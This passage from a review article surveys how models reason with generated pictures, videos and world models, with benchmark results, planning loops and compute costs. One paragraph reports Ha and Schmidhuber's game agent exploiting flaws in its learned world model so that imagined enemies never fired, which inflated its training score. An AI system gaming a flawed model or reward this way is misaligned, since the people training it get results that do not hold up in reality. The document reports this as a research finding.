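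If a drawing raises that probability from 20% to 40%, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. A misleading drawing lowers the probability and gets a negative score. Merely adding a second image can shift the probabilities, so the program also scored drawings made for other problems. The program accepted the best of the six only if it scored higher than nearly all of these unrelated drawings.

The scores suggest that most of ThinkMorph's drawings of unfamiliar maps were harmful. The average score was −9.1, so a typical drawing made the correct answer about 9,000 times less likely. Accepted drawings averaged +2.0. On search problems, there was almost no correlation between an attempt reaching the right answer and its drawing being helpful (0.02). Researchers who train on every solution with a correct answer will therefore include many useless drawings.

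In the last stage, the model learns to solve problems without the drawings. One copy, the student, receives only the original problem and writes out its reasoning. Another copy, the teacher, also receives the accepted drawing. Training moves the student's probability for each word towards the teacher's. The finished model, SelfThinker, answers entirely in text.

SelfThinker averaged 64.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.7% for ThinkMorph. Most of this gain does not depend on the drawings. When Chen and Huang gave the teacher random noise in place of a drawing, the student reached 61.8%, and with no second image it reached 60.7%. The 64.0% is also the best of 13 training runs, which averaged 62.4%. That average is 0.6 points higher than the result with noise and 1.7 points higher than the result with no second image.

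ThinkMorph's score was low partly because Chen and Huang had switched off its drawing. It often stopped at the point where it would have drawn, and on five of the benchmarks it gave a final answer to only 32% to 73% of the questions. SelfThinker learned to carry on in words, which it could also have learned from a teacher without pictures. But SelfThinker also improved on the questions that ThinkMorph had answered, so it learned more than how to finish. Chen and Huang also report that SelfThinker beat both control versions by 10.7 to 23.3 points in some separate tests of fine visual detail. The drawings may therefore have improved its visual perception more than the benchmark average suggests.

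### One model or a separate image generator

MVoT and BAGEL both draw pictures and read them, whereas Singhi and colleagues had one model request pictures from another. Li and colleagues tried both arrangements. When GPT-4o wrote the steps and MVoT drew the result of each one, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 74% to 86% on the maze, from 47% to 64% on the printer task and from 47% to 80% on FrozenLake. MVoT did better on its own, especially on the printer task, where it scored 95%. But MVoT had been trained on thousands of these puzzles and GPT-4o hadn't, so the difference may come entirely from that training rather than from having both abilities in one model.

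In *Ψ-0.6*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for a single model. Ψ-0.6 has eight billion parameters and represents text, images, depth, camera position and optical flow (how each part of an image moves) as tokens. Any of these can be an input or an output. The model can predict a new view from a photograph and a camera movement, or the camera movement between two photographs. Each prediction then becomes part of the input for the next.

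Suppose the question is whether sliding a box to the left would hide a cup. Ψ-0.6 uses the same network for every step of answering it. The network interprets the instruction and predicts the optical flow, in which the patches showing the box move left and the rest stay still. It then generates the scene after the move from this flow, and uses that scene to answer the question.

Aw and colleagues argue that a reasoning model with a separate image generator has to accept whatever pictures it gets. Feedback on the final answer can teach the reasoning model to ask for different pictures, but it usually can't improve the generator. If a single model both reasons and draws, the same feedback could in principle improve which picture it chooses, what the picture contains and how the model reads it. They also point out that the right form for a picture can depend on the task. For example, somebody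 naming things on a table can treat a bottle and its cap as one object, but a robot that has to open the bottle needs to treat them as two.

On FlowBench, where each instruction specifies how far to move an object in a room, Ψ-0.6 predicted the movement accurately in 56.4% of cases. A chain of three specialised programs, which find the object, trace its outline and estimate its depth, was accurate in 50.8%, even though it also received the camera's settings. The median error was almost the same for both, and Ψ-0.6's main advantage was that it rarely failed completely. The separate programs were much better at predicting the direction of movement, with an error of 1.4 degrees against 8.1, but in 15% of cases they predicted no movement at all.

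Better predictions did not lead to better answers. Aw and colleagues trained Ψ-0.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B, which outputs only text, on FlowBench questions about what would happen after a move. Qwen got 76.3% right and Ψ-0.6 got 73.1%. Ψ-0.6 led in only one of the eight categories, questions about whether the object would end up hidden, where a picture of the result should arguably help most. Both models had trained only on simulated rooms. On scenes from real robots, Qwen scored 59.6% and Ψ-0.6 scored 51.4%, and on questions about hidden objects Ψ-0.6 was exactly at chance.

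Using several steps raised Ψ-0.6's accuracy from 51.3% to 57.7% on MindCube, which tests piecing together a scene from a few views. In those steps, the model worked out the camera positions and picked the real photograph that faced the right way. It can also generate a view missing from the photographs, which is closer to imagining, but the reported gain did not come from this.

The reinforcement learning has a similar limitation. Ψ-0.6 learned to choose which depth maps, camera movements and optical flows to compute before answering questions about a video, and received a higher reward when these made the correct answer more likely. Accuracy rose by 5.6% in relative terms on familiar kinds of video and by 9.0% on four new benchmarks. The transfer is encouraging, but the model could only choose descriptions of frames it already had, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn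 when to imagine a new scene. The training also rewarded the choice of representation rather than the accuracy of what the model then generated.

### Puzzles unlike those in training

VisWorld-Eval's questions about real rooms are its tasks least like programmed puzzles. Of the tasks where drawing pictures helped, it helped least on these, raising BAGEL's overall accuracy from 34.8% to 38.4%. The whole gain came from two of the six kinds of question. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 60.9% on where an object is relative to the camera, and from 37.3% to 54.4% on where a region is. BAGEL can answer these by drawing the view after a left or right turn and checking whether the object appears. It did slightly worse with pictures on the other four kinds, such as how two objects lie relative to each other. Its drawings were often blurred, and it still confused directions when the viewpoint changed.

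In *WM-VLM*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried several training methods on rotation puzzles like those of Viveiros and colleagues, in which a model has to apply a demonstrated turn to a new shape. BAGEL trained by ThinkMorph's method scored 22.5% on flat shapes, where guessing would give 25%. On shapes made of cubes it scored 0%, because it produced neither pictures nor answers. A method that works for mazes and visual search doesn't necessarily work for rotation, even when the model is trained on thousands of rotation problems.

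Zha and colleagues' own system, WM-VLM, did much better. It adds a small branch to Qwen2.5-VL-7B that predicts the vectors the model's encoder would produce for the next picture, without drawing any pixels. They first trained only the branch, then trained the language model to answer using the branch's predictions. Training both together from the start failed. The predictions didn't help until they reached a certain quality, at which point accuracy jumped. BAGEL may avoid this problem because it can already draw before it is trained to reason with pictures.

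On flat shapes like those in training, WM-VLM scored 87.5%, compared with 48.3% for Qwen trained to reason only in text. On unfamiliar flat shapes the scores were 75.0% and 46.2%, and on unfamiliar cube shapes they were 71.8% and 55.5%. Replacing or corrupting the predictions sharply lowered accuracy, so the model uses them.

This is the best evidence so far that practice in imagining one set of shapes carries over to others, although the task stayed the same. But the predictions got worse much faster than the answers did. Zha and colleagues checked whether each prediction was closer to the correct picture than to the pictures from other problems. It was 96.5% of the time for familiar flat shapes, but only 13.4% of the time for unfamiliar cube shapes. When a cube-shape prediction failed this check, the model still answered 69.5% of the questions correctly. It may have needed only part of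 the imagined shape, such as the direction of one arm, to rule out the wrong options.

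## Tests of video models and world models as planners

In most tests so far, the question specified the change to the scene, such as a fold, a turn or a list of moves. A planner has to choose what to do, so it must imagine the results of many possible actions and compare them. World models can help with this, both in games and on real robot arms, but mostly when the goal is a few steps away. The models that make the most realistic videos are often not the most useful for planning.

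### The planning loop

Robots that plan with a world model usually follow a loop called model predictive control. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version for a robot arm that receives its goal as a photograph:

1. An encoder turns the camera's current image and the goal image into feature vectors.
2. The program draws a few hundred random sequences of actions.
3. The world model predicts the features that each sequence would lead to. It works one action at a time, and each prediction becomes part of the input for the next.
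4. The program scores each sequence by how far its final predicted features are from those of the goal.
5. The program keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan. The camera then takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

The score in step 4 is

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T ; z_now) − z_goal‖

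where z_now and z_goal are the features of the two images and P is the world model's prediction after T actions. A lower score is better.

Suppose a gripper slides along a rail by up to 5 cm per move, and the goal photograph shows it 12 cm to the right. The program compares three plans of two moves each. Moving 5 cm and then another 5 would leave the gripper 2 cm short, moving 2 and then 4 would leave it 6 cm short, and moving 5 and then back 2 would leave it 9 cm short. The first plan ends closest to the goal, so the robot makes that plan's first move, but the gripper sticks and travels only 4 cm. The next image shows this, and the program plans for the remaining 8 cm instead of the expected 7.

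Without new images, a model's errors build up. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, about 60% of its ten-step rollouts (0.95¹⁰) will be free of error, and only 21% of its thirty-step rollouts. To get 90% of ten-step rollouts right, it would need to be about 99% accurate on each step. Real errors aren't independent, because a wrong prediction gives the model a strange input for the next step. But a planner can work with imperfect rollouts as long as the best plan still gets the best score, and an error that shifts every plan's predicted outcome by the same centimetre may not affect which plan that is.

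Longer plans are also harder to find by search. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 100 two-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans.

### How far ahead a world model is useful

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measures how far ahead a world model can guide planning on simulated robot-arm tasks. Using successful demonstrations, the researchers had a world model imagine the results of the expert's next five steps of actions and of 100 random alternatives, then checked which result came closest to an image from later in the demonstration. The expert's actions reliably ranked in the top tenth only when that image was five to ten steps ahead, depending on the visual encoder. The tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend the range.

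Alrasheed and colleagues found that something other than compounding errors caused planning to fail more often on distant targets. They replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. With five-step rollouts, the planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% of the time when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps.

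The problem is that the planner picks whichever plan ends closest to the goal, even though a five-step rollout ends far short of a distant one. Good plans often begin with a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping, and a detour can score worse than a useless movement toward the goal.

In another experiment, the planner had to complete whole tasks, with 20 attempts at each of 16.

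| How far the planner imagined, and what it could see | Success |
|---|---|
| Five steps, first image only | 23% |
| Five steps, new image after every action | 30% |
| Thirty steps, first image only | 36% |
| Thirty steps, new image after every action | 52% |
| Five steps, new images, and a target image five steps ahead | 76% |

Thirty-step rollouts took six times as much computation, but they still reached 47% with new images when limited to the same computation as the five-step planner. Nearby targets helped much more, but they came from an expert's completion of the same task. In a related comparison, a planner with such targets and an untrained predictor succeeded only 0.8% of the time. The planner therefore needed both a trained world model and someone to break up the task. *H-JEPA* (2026) takes another approach to long plans, stacking several world models that predict over increasingly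 long time scales.

A world model can also check plans that another system proposes. Alrasheed and colleagues had a vision-language-action model, which maps images and an instruction directly to robot actions, propose eight action sequences at each step. The world model then picked the one that ended closest to a nearby target image. The success rate rose from 65% to 77% on the main tasks and from 25% to 49% on close variants of familiar ones. It stayed near zero on tasks with new objects or movements, since choosing among eight bad proposals doesn't help.

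### Practising inside a world model

A machine can also use a world model to practice before it acts. A policy, a network that chooses actions, learns by trial and error inside the world model instead of in the real environment. As *LeWorldModel* (2026) points out, the trained policy then acts directly and no longer needs the world model.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an influential early world-model agent with three parts. One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short code. A second predicted the next code from the current code and action. A third, tiny network chose the actions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent was the first to pass the usual threshold for solving a car racing game.

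In a second game, based on Doom, the agent had to dodge fireballs, and it learned entirely inside the model's "dream". At first, the agent found ways to move that stopped the imagined monsters from ever firing, so it survived for about 2,000 time steps in the dream but only about 200 in the real game, no better than random play. Ha and Schmidhuber fixed this by making the model's predictions more random, which made the dream harder to exploit. The agent then averaged about 1,100 steps in the real game, where 750 counted as success. Any planner that searches for high scores inside a learned model can run into this problem, because the search also finds the model's mistakes.

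The Dreamer systems trained their perception and prediction components together. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. It kept playing the real game as it learned.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings without interacting with the game. The recordings contained 2,541 hours of people playing, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases. In the first, one network learned to compress frames into vectors from which it could rebuild the picture, and another learned to predict the next frame's vectors from earlier frames and actions, using four denoising steps. In the second, the system learned to copy the players' actions and to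 predict rewards for tasks such as collecting wood. In the third, it practised in imagined rollouts. Each rollout started from a recorded scene, after which the policy chose every action and the world model predicted every frame.

The policy learned from an estimate of total future reward. Leaving out a term for the end of an episode, this is

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward at step t, v_t is a learned estimate of the later rewards, and λ sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to that estimate. The discount γ is 0.997, so at 20 frames per second, a reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5% of its value. If an action turned out better than v_t predicted, training made it more likely. A penalty kept the policy close to the behavior it had copied from people.

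The estimate v_t matters because it can credit progress towards a reward that comes after the rollout ends. The planners that Alrasheed and colleagues tested had no such estimate, as they only measured how close the goal looked.

In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. A policy that started from a pretrained vision-language model and was trained only to imitate players made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Even the 0.7% is notable, because experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. But a fixed list of intermediate tasks guided the agent, so it didn't have to work out that it needed an iron pickaxe to get a diamond.

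Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside several world models. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, in Dreamer 4, but only five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill the scene with large structures that nobody had built, which made it useless for practising building even though the result looked like Minecraft.

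### The case for predicting features

Dreamer's vectors have to contain enough detail to rebuild the picture. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that this wastes effort. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field, where a model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every blade of grass, which is impossible and, for most purposes, unnecessary. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts the features an encoder would extract from the next image. In principle, these features can include the path of a moving ball and leave out the grass.

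This kind of training can fail if the encoder turns every image into the same vector, because the predictor would then always be right without learning anything. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a second encoder, a slowly updated average of the first that the training error cannot change directly. The model learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of hidden patches. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how an arm's movements would change the scene.

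They tested the resulting model in two labs not in the training data. The robot picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials, averaged over both labs, compared with 15% for Octo, a policy trained to copy demonstrations. In one lab, they also compared the model with Cosmos, a video generator they had trained on the same kind of robot data.

| | Cosmos, predicting video | V-JEPA 2, predicting features |
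|---|---|---|
| Planning time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

The difference in speed is larger than it looks because Cosmos also tried fewer candidates. It tried 80 in each of ten rounds, 800 in total, at about 0.3 seconds each. V-JEPA 2 tried 8,000 at about 0.002 seconds each, so it was roughly 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos may have done worse partly because it searched less, not only because its predictions were worse.

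The success rates are also rough, since each comes from only ten trials. V-JEPA 2 even succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it. Both models looked only one action ahead. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied photographs of the object in the gripper and near its destination, the same sort of help that Alrasheed and colleagues found so valuable. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

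Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *LaLa-World*. They wrote the robots' actions as sentences, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so that one model could learn from several kinds of robot as well as from captioned videos and edited images. They then trained a feature predictor and a generative model with the same data, visual encoder and instructions, and about the same number of parameters. The feature predictor scored 59.4% on planning, and the generative model 48.0%. The feature predictor also planned 13.9 times faster when the generative model used five denoising steps per prediction, and 2.9 times faster when it used one.

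This is good evidence that planning doesn't require a model to generate detailed futures by denoising. It is weaker evidence about whether planning requires pixels, because the generative model also worked with the encoder's features and the planner scored its predictions in that form. More denoising steps might have helped, since five did better than one. Song and colleagues didn't test 50 steps because that would have taken about 25 days on eight powerful processors.

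### The case for keeping pixels

*PAN* (2025), by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, argues that feature predictors can discard details that affect what happens next. An encoder that ignores grass, for example, may also ignore a thin wire in it. A model that has to reconstruct the next image can't discard details as easily, because a missing detail shows up as an error in the picture. PAN predicts changes in a compressed state but learns by turning each predicted state back into video.

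The argument is strongest when nobody knows the future task. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), another version of Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, says that an image encoder trained together with a model that predicts rewards may focus on what matters for the current task, but may then need retraining to be useful for another. A robot that has only stacked boxes has not needed to represent their labels, and will have trouble if someone asks for the box marked "fragile".

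Some experiments support predicting pixels. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* separately removed the training signals from reconstructing images and from predicting rewards, and found that Dreamer relied mostly on image reconstruction. Zenke Lab's *New paper*, which introduces a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, says earlier attempts to do without it consistently did worse on hard benchmarks, though the lab presents its own version as the exception. *DUET-DINO* (2026) notes that feature predictors also mostly rely on a single external camera and have trouble with fine control of a robot arm.

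But reconstruction only forces a model to keep what noticeably changes the picture. A thin wire covers few pixels, so missing it adds much less error than drawing a lawn wrongly. For the robot tasks tested so far, the evidence favours predicting features over reconstructing images, largely because comparing thousands of plans takes little compute with features. Those tasks mostly involve moving one object on a table, where few details matter.

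### Solving a puzzle on video

Video generators are now good enough that researchers test whether they can reason. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners*, gave Google's Veo 3 an image and an instruction, such as a maze and a request to move a red square to the exit. They generated over 18,000 videos across 62 informal and seven measured tasks. Veo 3 could often do things nobody had specifically trained it to do, including finding edges, using simple tools and solving mazes. The researchers call this "chain-of-frames" reasoning because each frame can build on the last, as words do in a chain of thought.

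For 78% of five-by-five mazes, at least one of the model's ten videos was correct, compared with 14% for Veo 2. A 14% chance of success per video would be enough to reach 78%, if the chance were the same for every maze and independent across videos, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ is about 0.78. A planner would also have to identify the correct video without already knowing the solution.

Veo also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and that model could solve some puzzles before the video begins. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone, so the video model probably does much of the solving for mazes.

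*Thinking with Video* (2025), by Tong, Mou and colleagues, tested OpenAI's Sora 2 on visual puzzles and ordinary written questions. Sora 2 matched or beat leading vision-language models on some puzzles that require judging lines and positions by eye. It also got 92% on a set of mathematics problems by writing or speaking the answer in a video, but the working shown was often wrong or unreadable even when the answer was right. When the researchers switched off prompt rewriting in another video model, Wan 2.5, its accuracy on written questions fell almost to zero. The language model that rewrote the prompts had most likely solved the problems, and the video model had copied out the answers.

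The visual puzzles are better evidence of reasoning in video, although the newer Veo 3.1 never beat chance on the Rush Hour puzzles in *MentisOculi*. Even when a video shows the right route through a maze, a person or a program still has to read the route from the frames before it can be used to make a decision.

*PAN* tests whether a world model can help choose actions. A vision-language model proposes several actions, the world model simulates the result of each, and the vision-language model picks the action whose result looks best. *PAN* reports that the vision-language model succeeded more often with the PAN world model than alone or with other world models. In benchmark tests, PAN scored 70.3 out of 100 for simulating the actions of a character or robot, but 47.1 for simulating changes to the surroundings, such as removing a chair.

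A model used for planning has to show the results of the action it was given, and realism is a poor guide to whether it does. If a robot is considering pushing a cup to the left, a realistic video of the cup moving to the right would mislead it. Researchers can measure how faithfully a model follows actions by giving the same actions to the model and a physics engine and comparing the frames. *World-in-World* (2025) tested video models in four settings where an agent acted on what it imagined, and found that faithfulness to the action mattered more than visual quality. Further training on examples of actions and their results also helped more than switching to a better video generator. *WorldArena* (2026) found that Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 made the best-looking videos but had only a limited advantage on measures relevant to robots.

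### Imagining another viewpoint

Many spatial questions require only a change of viewpoint, such as whether a lamp will be in front of you if you are facing the sofa and turn left. *MindJourney* (2025) pairs a vision-language model with a video model to answer such questions. The vision-language model suggests short camera movements, the video model generates the views along the way, and the vision-language model answers using the most useful ones. Without any further training, this raised accuracy on SAT, a benchmark of spatial questions, by about 8% on average.

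After a small turn, most of the imagined view comes from things already visible in the photograph. After a half turn, the video model has to invent nearly everything, and it may add objects that aren't there, such as a lamp. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) therefore has the model first decide whether the photographs already contain enough information. It found that imagined views were essential for some questions and harmful for others, and that calling the world model selectively could match or beat calling it every time, with far fewer calls. The reinforcement learning that Aw and colleagues used on Ψ-0.6 never involved imagining a new view, so it doesn't show whether training can improve this decision.

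### Remembering what is out of sight

When a planner's view moves away from a table and back, the same cup should still be there. Whether the cup persists depends on how the world model stores the scene.

The simplest method is to keep past frames and generate each new frame from them. Dreamer 4 keeps 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, which is several times more than the earlier Minecraft models Hafner and colleagues compared it with. If a player builds a wall, walks away for ten seconds and turns around, the model no longer has any frame that showed the wall and has to make up what is there.

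Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates explorable worlds from a text prompt, also works from past frames. Announcing it in August 2025, the company said that the worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that the model could retain details for up to about a minute. World Labs, a competitor, classes it as a renderer with no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. Hafner and colleagues, who were also at Google DeepMind, write that models like it still have trouble with the exact physics of handling objects. Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and a single general-purpose "interact" button, which severely limits what an agent could plan inside it.

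Keeping more frames takes a lot of compute. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) estimates that an hour of high-resolution interaction would require attending to well over 100 million tokens. The company claims that its own frame-based model, also called RTFM, generates worlds that persist for as long as someone explores them.

A longer memory may not help a world model if the memory contains errors. In *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), an agent explored a grid of rooms, and a world model had to redraw each room when the agent came back to it. A longer memory helped when it held the true images, but not when it held the model's own redrawings, as it would during a long imagined plan. If the model leaves a door out of a redrawing, a longer memory preserves the mistake.

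The other method is to store the scene as a three-dimensional object. A program can then keep the cup at its coordinates until something moves it, and every view will show it in the same location in the scene. World Labs' *Atlas*, introduced in September 2026, combines the two methods. It gives each input image a position in space and uses these placed images to generate new views. It can also output an explicit 3D scene for other programs to use. World Labs claims that the scene stays consistent however often the camera path changes, and that two or three photographs are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction.

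One of the company's demonstrations helps in judging that claim. Atlas generated an aerial view from a single photograph of a garden. The garden was accurate, but the buildings around it were invented. A second photograph corrected the cottage next to the garden, but Atlas still invented the main house until it received a third. An invented house can be consistent from every angle, so consistency alone doesn't show which parts of a scene came from the photographs and which Atlas invented. A robot planning a route past the house would need that information.

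An explicit 3D scene also doesn't predict anything by itself. *PAN* points out that models of this kind typically capture shape and layout but not movement, other agents or any action beyond navigation. To plan how to clear a table, a robot needs a scene that stays the same until someone acts on it and then changes correctly. Atlas and similar systems mainly address the first requirement, while Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 mainly address the second.

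## What imagining costs in computation

V-JEPA 2 planned a robot's next action in 16 seconds, while a video generator took four minutes. V-JEPA 2 was faster because it predicted features instead of drawing images. For models that draw while they reason, one picture can take hundreds of times as much arithmetic as a few paragraphs of text, although the difference in waiting time is much smaller. Much of this computation is avoidable, because on many tasks the picture doesn't change the answer, and where it does, a rough sketch often works almost as well as a finished picture.

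### An estimate for one picture

BAGEL uses seven billion parameters for each token. Running one token through the network once, here called a token pass, takes about two operations per parameter, or 14 billion operations. Reasoning in 500 tokens of text therefore takes 500 token passes. That length is realistic, since *Visual-OPSD* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 452 text tokens per question for ThinkMorph, the version of BAGEL trained to draw.

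For a picture, the count has three parts:

1. BAGEL's compressor shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction, and the model then groups the result into patches of two by two, as Deng and colleagues describe. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels therefore becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens.
2. The network processes all 1,024 tokens at every denoising step, and ThinkMorph takes 49 steps.
3. Each step can need three passes because of a technique called guidance. The network makes one prediction with everything it has been given, one without the text and one without the earlier pictures. The program then exaggerates the differences, so that the new picture follows its instructions more closely.

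Generating the image takes 1,024 × 49 × 3 = 150,528 token passes, about 300 times as many as the text. The model must then process the finished image. For this, BAGEL keeps the 1,024 clean tokens and adds roughly 1,300 patches from the encoder it uses for understanding images. These 2,300 or so passes are far fewer than generating the image takes, but still more than four times as many as the text takes.

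The estimate depends heavily on the settings. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) confirms that a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 4,096 tokens in BAGEL. At the low end of the range, *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes models that use 256 tokens per picture and 25 denoising steps.

| What the model produces | Token passes | Multiple of the text |
|---|---|---|
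| 500 tokens of text | 500 | 1 |
| 512-pixel picture, 49 steps, three passes each | 150,528 | 301 |
| 1,024-pixel picture, same settings | 602,112 | 1,204 |
| 512-pixel picture, 8 steps, three passes each | 24,576 | 49 |
| 256-token picture, 25 steps, two passes each | 12,800 | 26 |

### Why the wait is shorter than the arithmetic suggests

Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model needs 500 successive passes to write 500 tokens. In every pass, the chip fetches all seven billion weights from memory and uses them on a single token. The fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so most of the chip's computing capacity sits idle. The tokens of a picture go through the network together, so one fetch serves 1,024 of them. The picture needs 49 × 3 = 147 fetches, compared with 500 for the text.

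Lu, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Hyper-Bagel* that BAGEL writes 98.3 tokens a second on one Nvidia A100 chip, so 500 tokens take about five seconds. The picture needs 150,528 × 14 billion operations, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁵, which is about 300 times as many as the text needs. If the same chip sustains 150 trillion operations a second, roughly half its advertised maximum, the picture takes 14 seconds, only about three times as long as the text.

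*Sketch, Don't Paint*, by Lu and colleagues, reports how long ThinkMorph took per question on several benchmarks, running on consumer graphics cards. ThinkMorph took 38 to 73 seconds when it drew, 17 to 38 seconds when it reasoned only in text, and at most 1.1 seconds when it answered directly. Drawing roughly doubled the time compared with reasoning only in text, so about half of the extra time over a direct answer came from drawing and the rest from reasoning in text.

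Li and colleagues report a much larger gap, 142.8 seconds with drawing and 10.0 without. But the 10.0 seconds is for a retrained model that writes less than half as much text as ThinkMorph. At the same speed per token, ThinkMorph's text would take about 22 seconds, so drawing would be about six times slower instead of 14.

### Video and what companies charge for it

Suppose a video compressor keeps the first frame and merges every four later frames into one. A 193-frame clip then has as many tokens as 49 pictures. At the same settings, it needs about 7.4 million token passes, nearly 15,000 times as many as the text. This count leaves out attention, in which the network compares tokens with one another. Because the clip has 49 times as many tokens as a single picture, each pass over it involves about 2,400 times as many comparisons.

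In practice, Wan-R1, a video model trained to solve mazes, took 167 seconds to generate a clip of this length on one card, about eight times as long as ThinkMorph needs for one picture. Wan-R1 is a smaller network, with five billion parameters, and compresses video more tightly than the estimate assumes. Cutting its denoising steps from 50 to eight reduced the time only to 48 seconds. These two measurements imply that about 25 seconds of each run is work that doesn't depend on the number of steps, such as turning the result back into frames.

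Prices differ far more than running times. *MentisOculi* reports that one attempt at a puzzle with the video generator Veo 3.1 cost $3.20. That was over 21 times the cost of Gemini 2.5 reasoning with images and over 60,000 times the cost of Gemini 2.5 reasoning in text, which implies costs of about 15 cents and 0.005 cents. All three solved similarly few puzzles. Prices reflect business decisions as well as computation, and the text answers must have been very short to cost so little. A model that reasoned at length in text would cost more, but still far less than the video generator.

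### What happens when the picture is removed

To find out which pictures are worth the computation, Lu and colleagues changed only the picture, keeping ThinkMorph's question and opening text the same. They regenerated the picture from different noise, stopped the denoising early, left the picture out, or replaced it with something useless. They found three cases.

On mazes, the answer depends on the picture. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 24.2% without the picture, and to 20.3% when raw noise replaced it.

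Leaving out the generated picture changed accuracy by at most two points on jigsaw puzzles, charts and a test of visual detail, and saved about half the time. On the jigsaws and the visual detail test, ThinkMorph gave the same answer with and without a picture on 95% to 97% of questions, about as often as with two different pictures. On one set of jigsaws, it stated its answer before drawing the picture in 41% of questions, and it almost never changed an answer it had stated.

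As described earlier, using the picture lowered the score on V*, but this effect depends on the model as well as the task. Another version of BAGEL, trained on the Zebra-CoT dataset, scored 52.9% on V* with its pictures and 40.3% without them.

The maze result is uncertain, because Li and colleagues also stopped ThinkMorph from drawing while it solved mazes, and its accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.3%. The two groups report similar accuracy with pictures, but their results without pictures differ by almost 50 points. Lu and colleagues had reworded the questions to match ThinkMorph's training, so that it would solve the maze it was given and not repeat a worked example from the standard prompt. They also let it write its usual opening before skipping the picture, and announcing a drawing that never appears may lower the model's accuracy. Until someone compares the two setups directly, the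 safest reading is that ThinkMorph relies on its drawing under some prompts and can plan in words under others.

### Choosing whether to draw

If the value of a picture varies this much, always drawing one wastes computation. Lu and colleagues propose a test for choosing a method, which they tried on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. For each combination, they take ten questions with known answers and try answering directly, reasoning in text, and drawing. They then use the most accurate method for all the other questions, or the one that needs the least computation if there is a tie.

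| Rule for choosing | ThinkMorph (seven benchmarks) | Bagel-Zebra-CoT (six) | BAGEL-Canvas (one) | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 65.2% | 52.1% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Always reason in text | 63.5% | 41.6% | 83.7% | 55.6% |
| Always draw | 69.9% | 46.4% | 82.7% | 60.7% |
| Choose from ten examples | 74.6% | 51.5% | 81.0% | 65.1% |
| Best choice in hindsight | 76.0% | 54.6% | 83.7% | 67.4% |

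Choosing from ten examples raised average accuracy from 60.7% to 65.1%, and choosing from 20 raised it to 65.7%. Direct answers were the best choice in nine of the 14 cases and were by far the fastest.

Only ThinkMorph benefited from choosing a method separately for each benchmark. The other two models did slightly better with one fixed method, direct answers for one and text for the other. If the best fixed method for each model were known in advance, using it would average about 63.3%, so choosing with ten examples adds about two points. The examples are most useful when the methods differ widely, as on mazes, because ten questions can't reliably detect a difference of a few points.

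A system can also decide for each question whether to imagine. *When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models that use a video model to generate views from other positions. Generating views for every question raised accuracy on SAT, a set of spatial questions about real photographs, from 62.0% to 66.6%, but took about 30 times as long. The imagined views helped on 14% of the questions, and on 54% the model was right without them. It would have scored 75.3% if it had used imagined views only when they led to a correct answer.

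The AVIC system has the vision-language model decide whether it needs another view and, if so, plan a short camera movement. With GPT-4.1, it scored 79.3% and called the video model 0.73 times per question on average. MindJourney, which always explores, scored 77.3% with 12.34 calls. The two-point lead amounts to only three questions out of 150, so the main result is the reduction in video-model calls. A version that decided whether to look but didn't plan where to look scored 73.3%, slightly below GPT-4.1 with no imagined views. One imagined view raised accuracy from 74% to 76% and a second raised it to 80%, but further views brought no gain.

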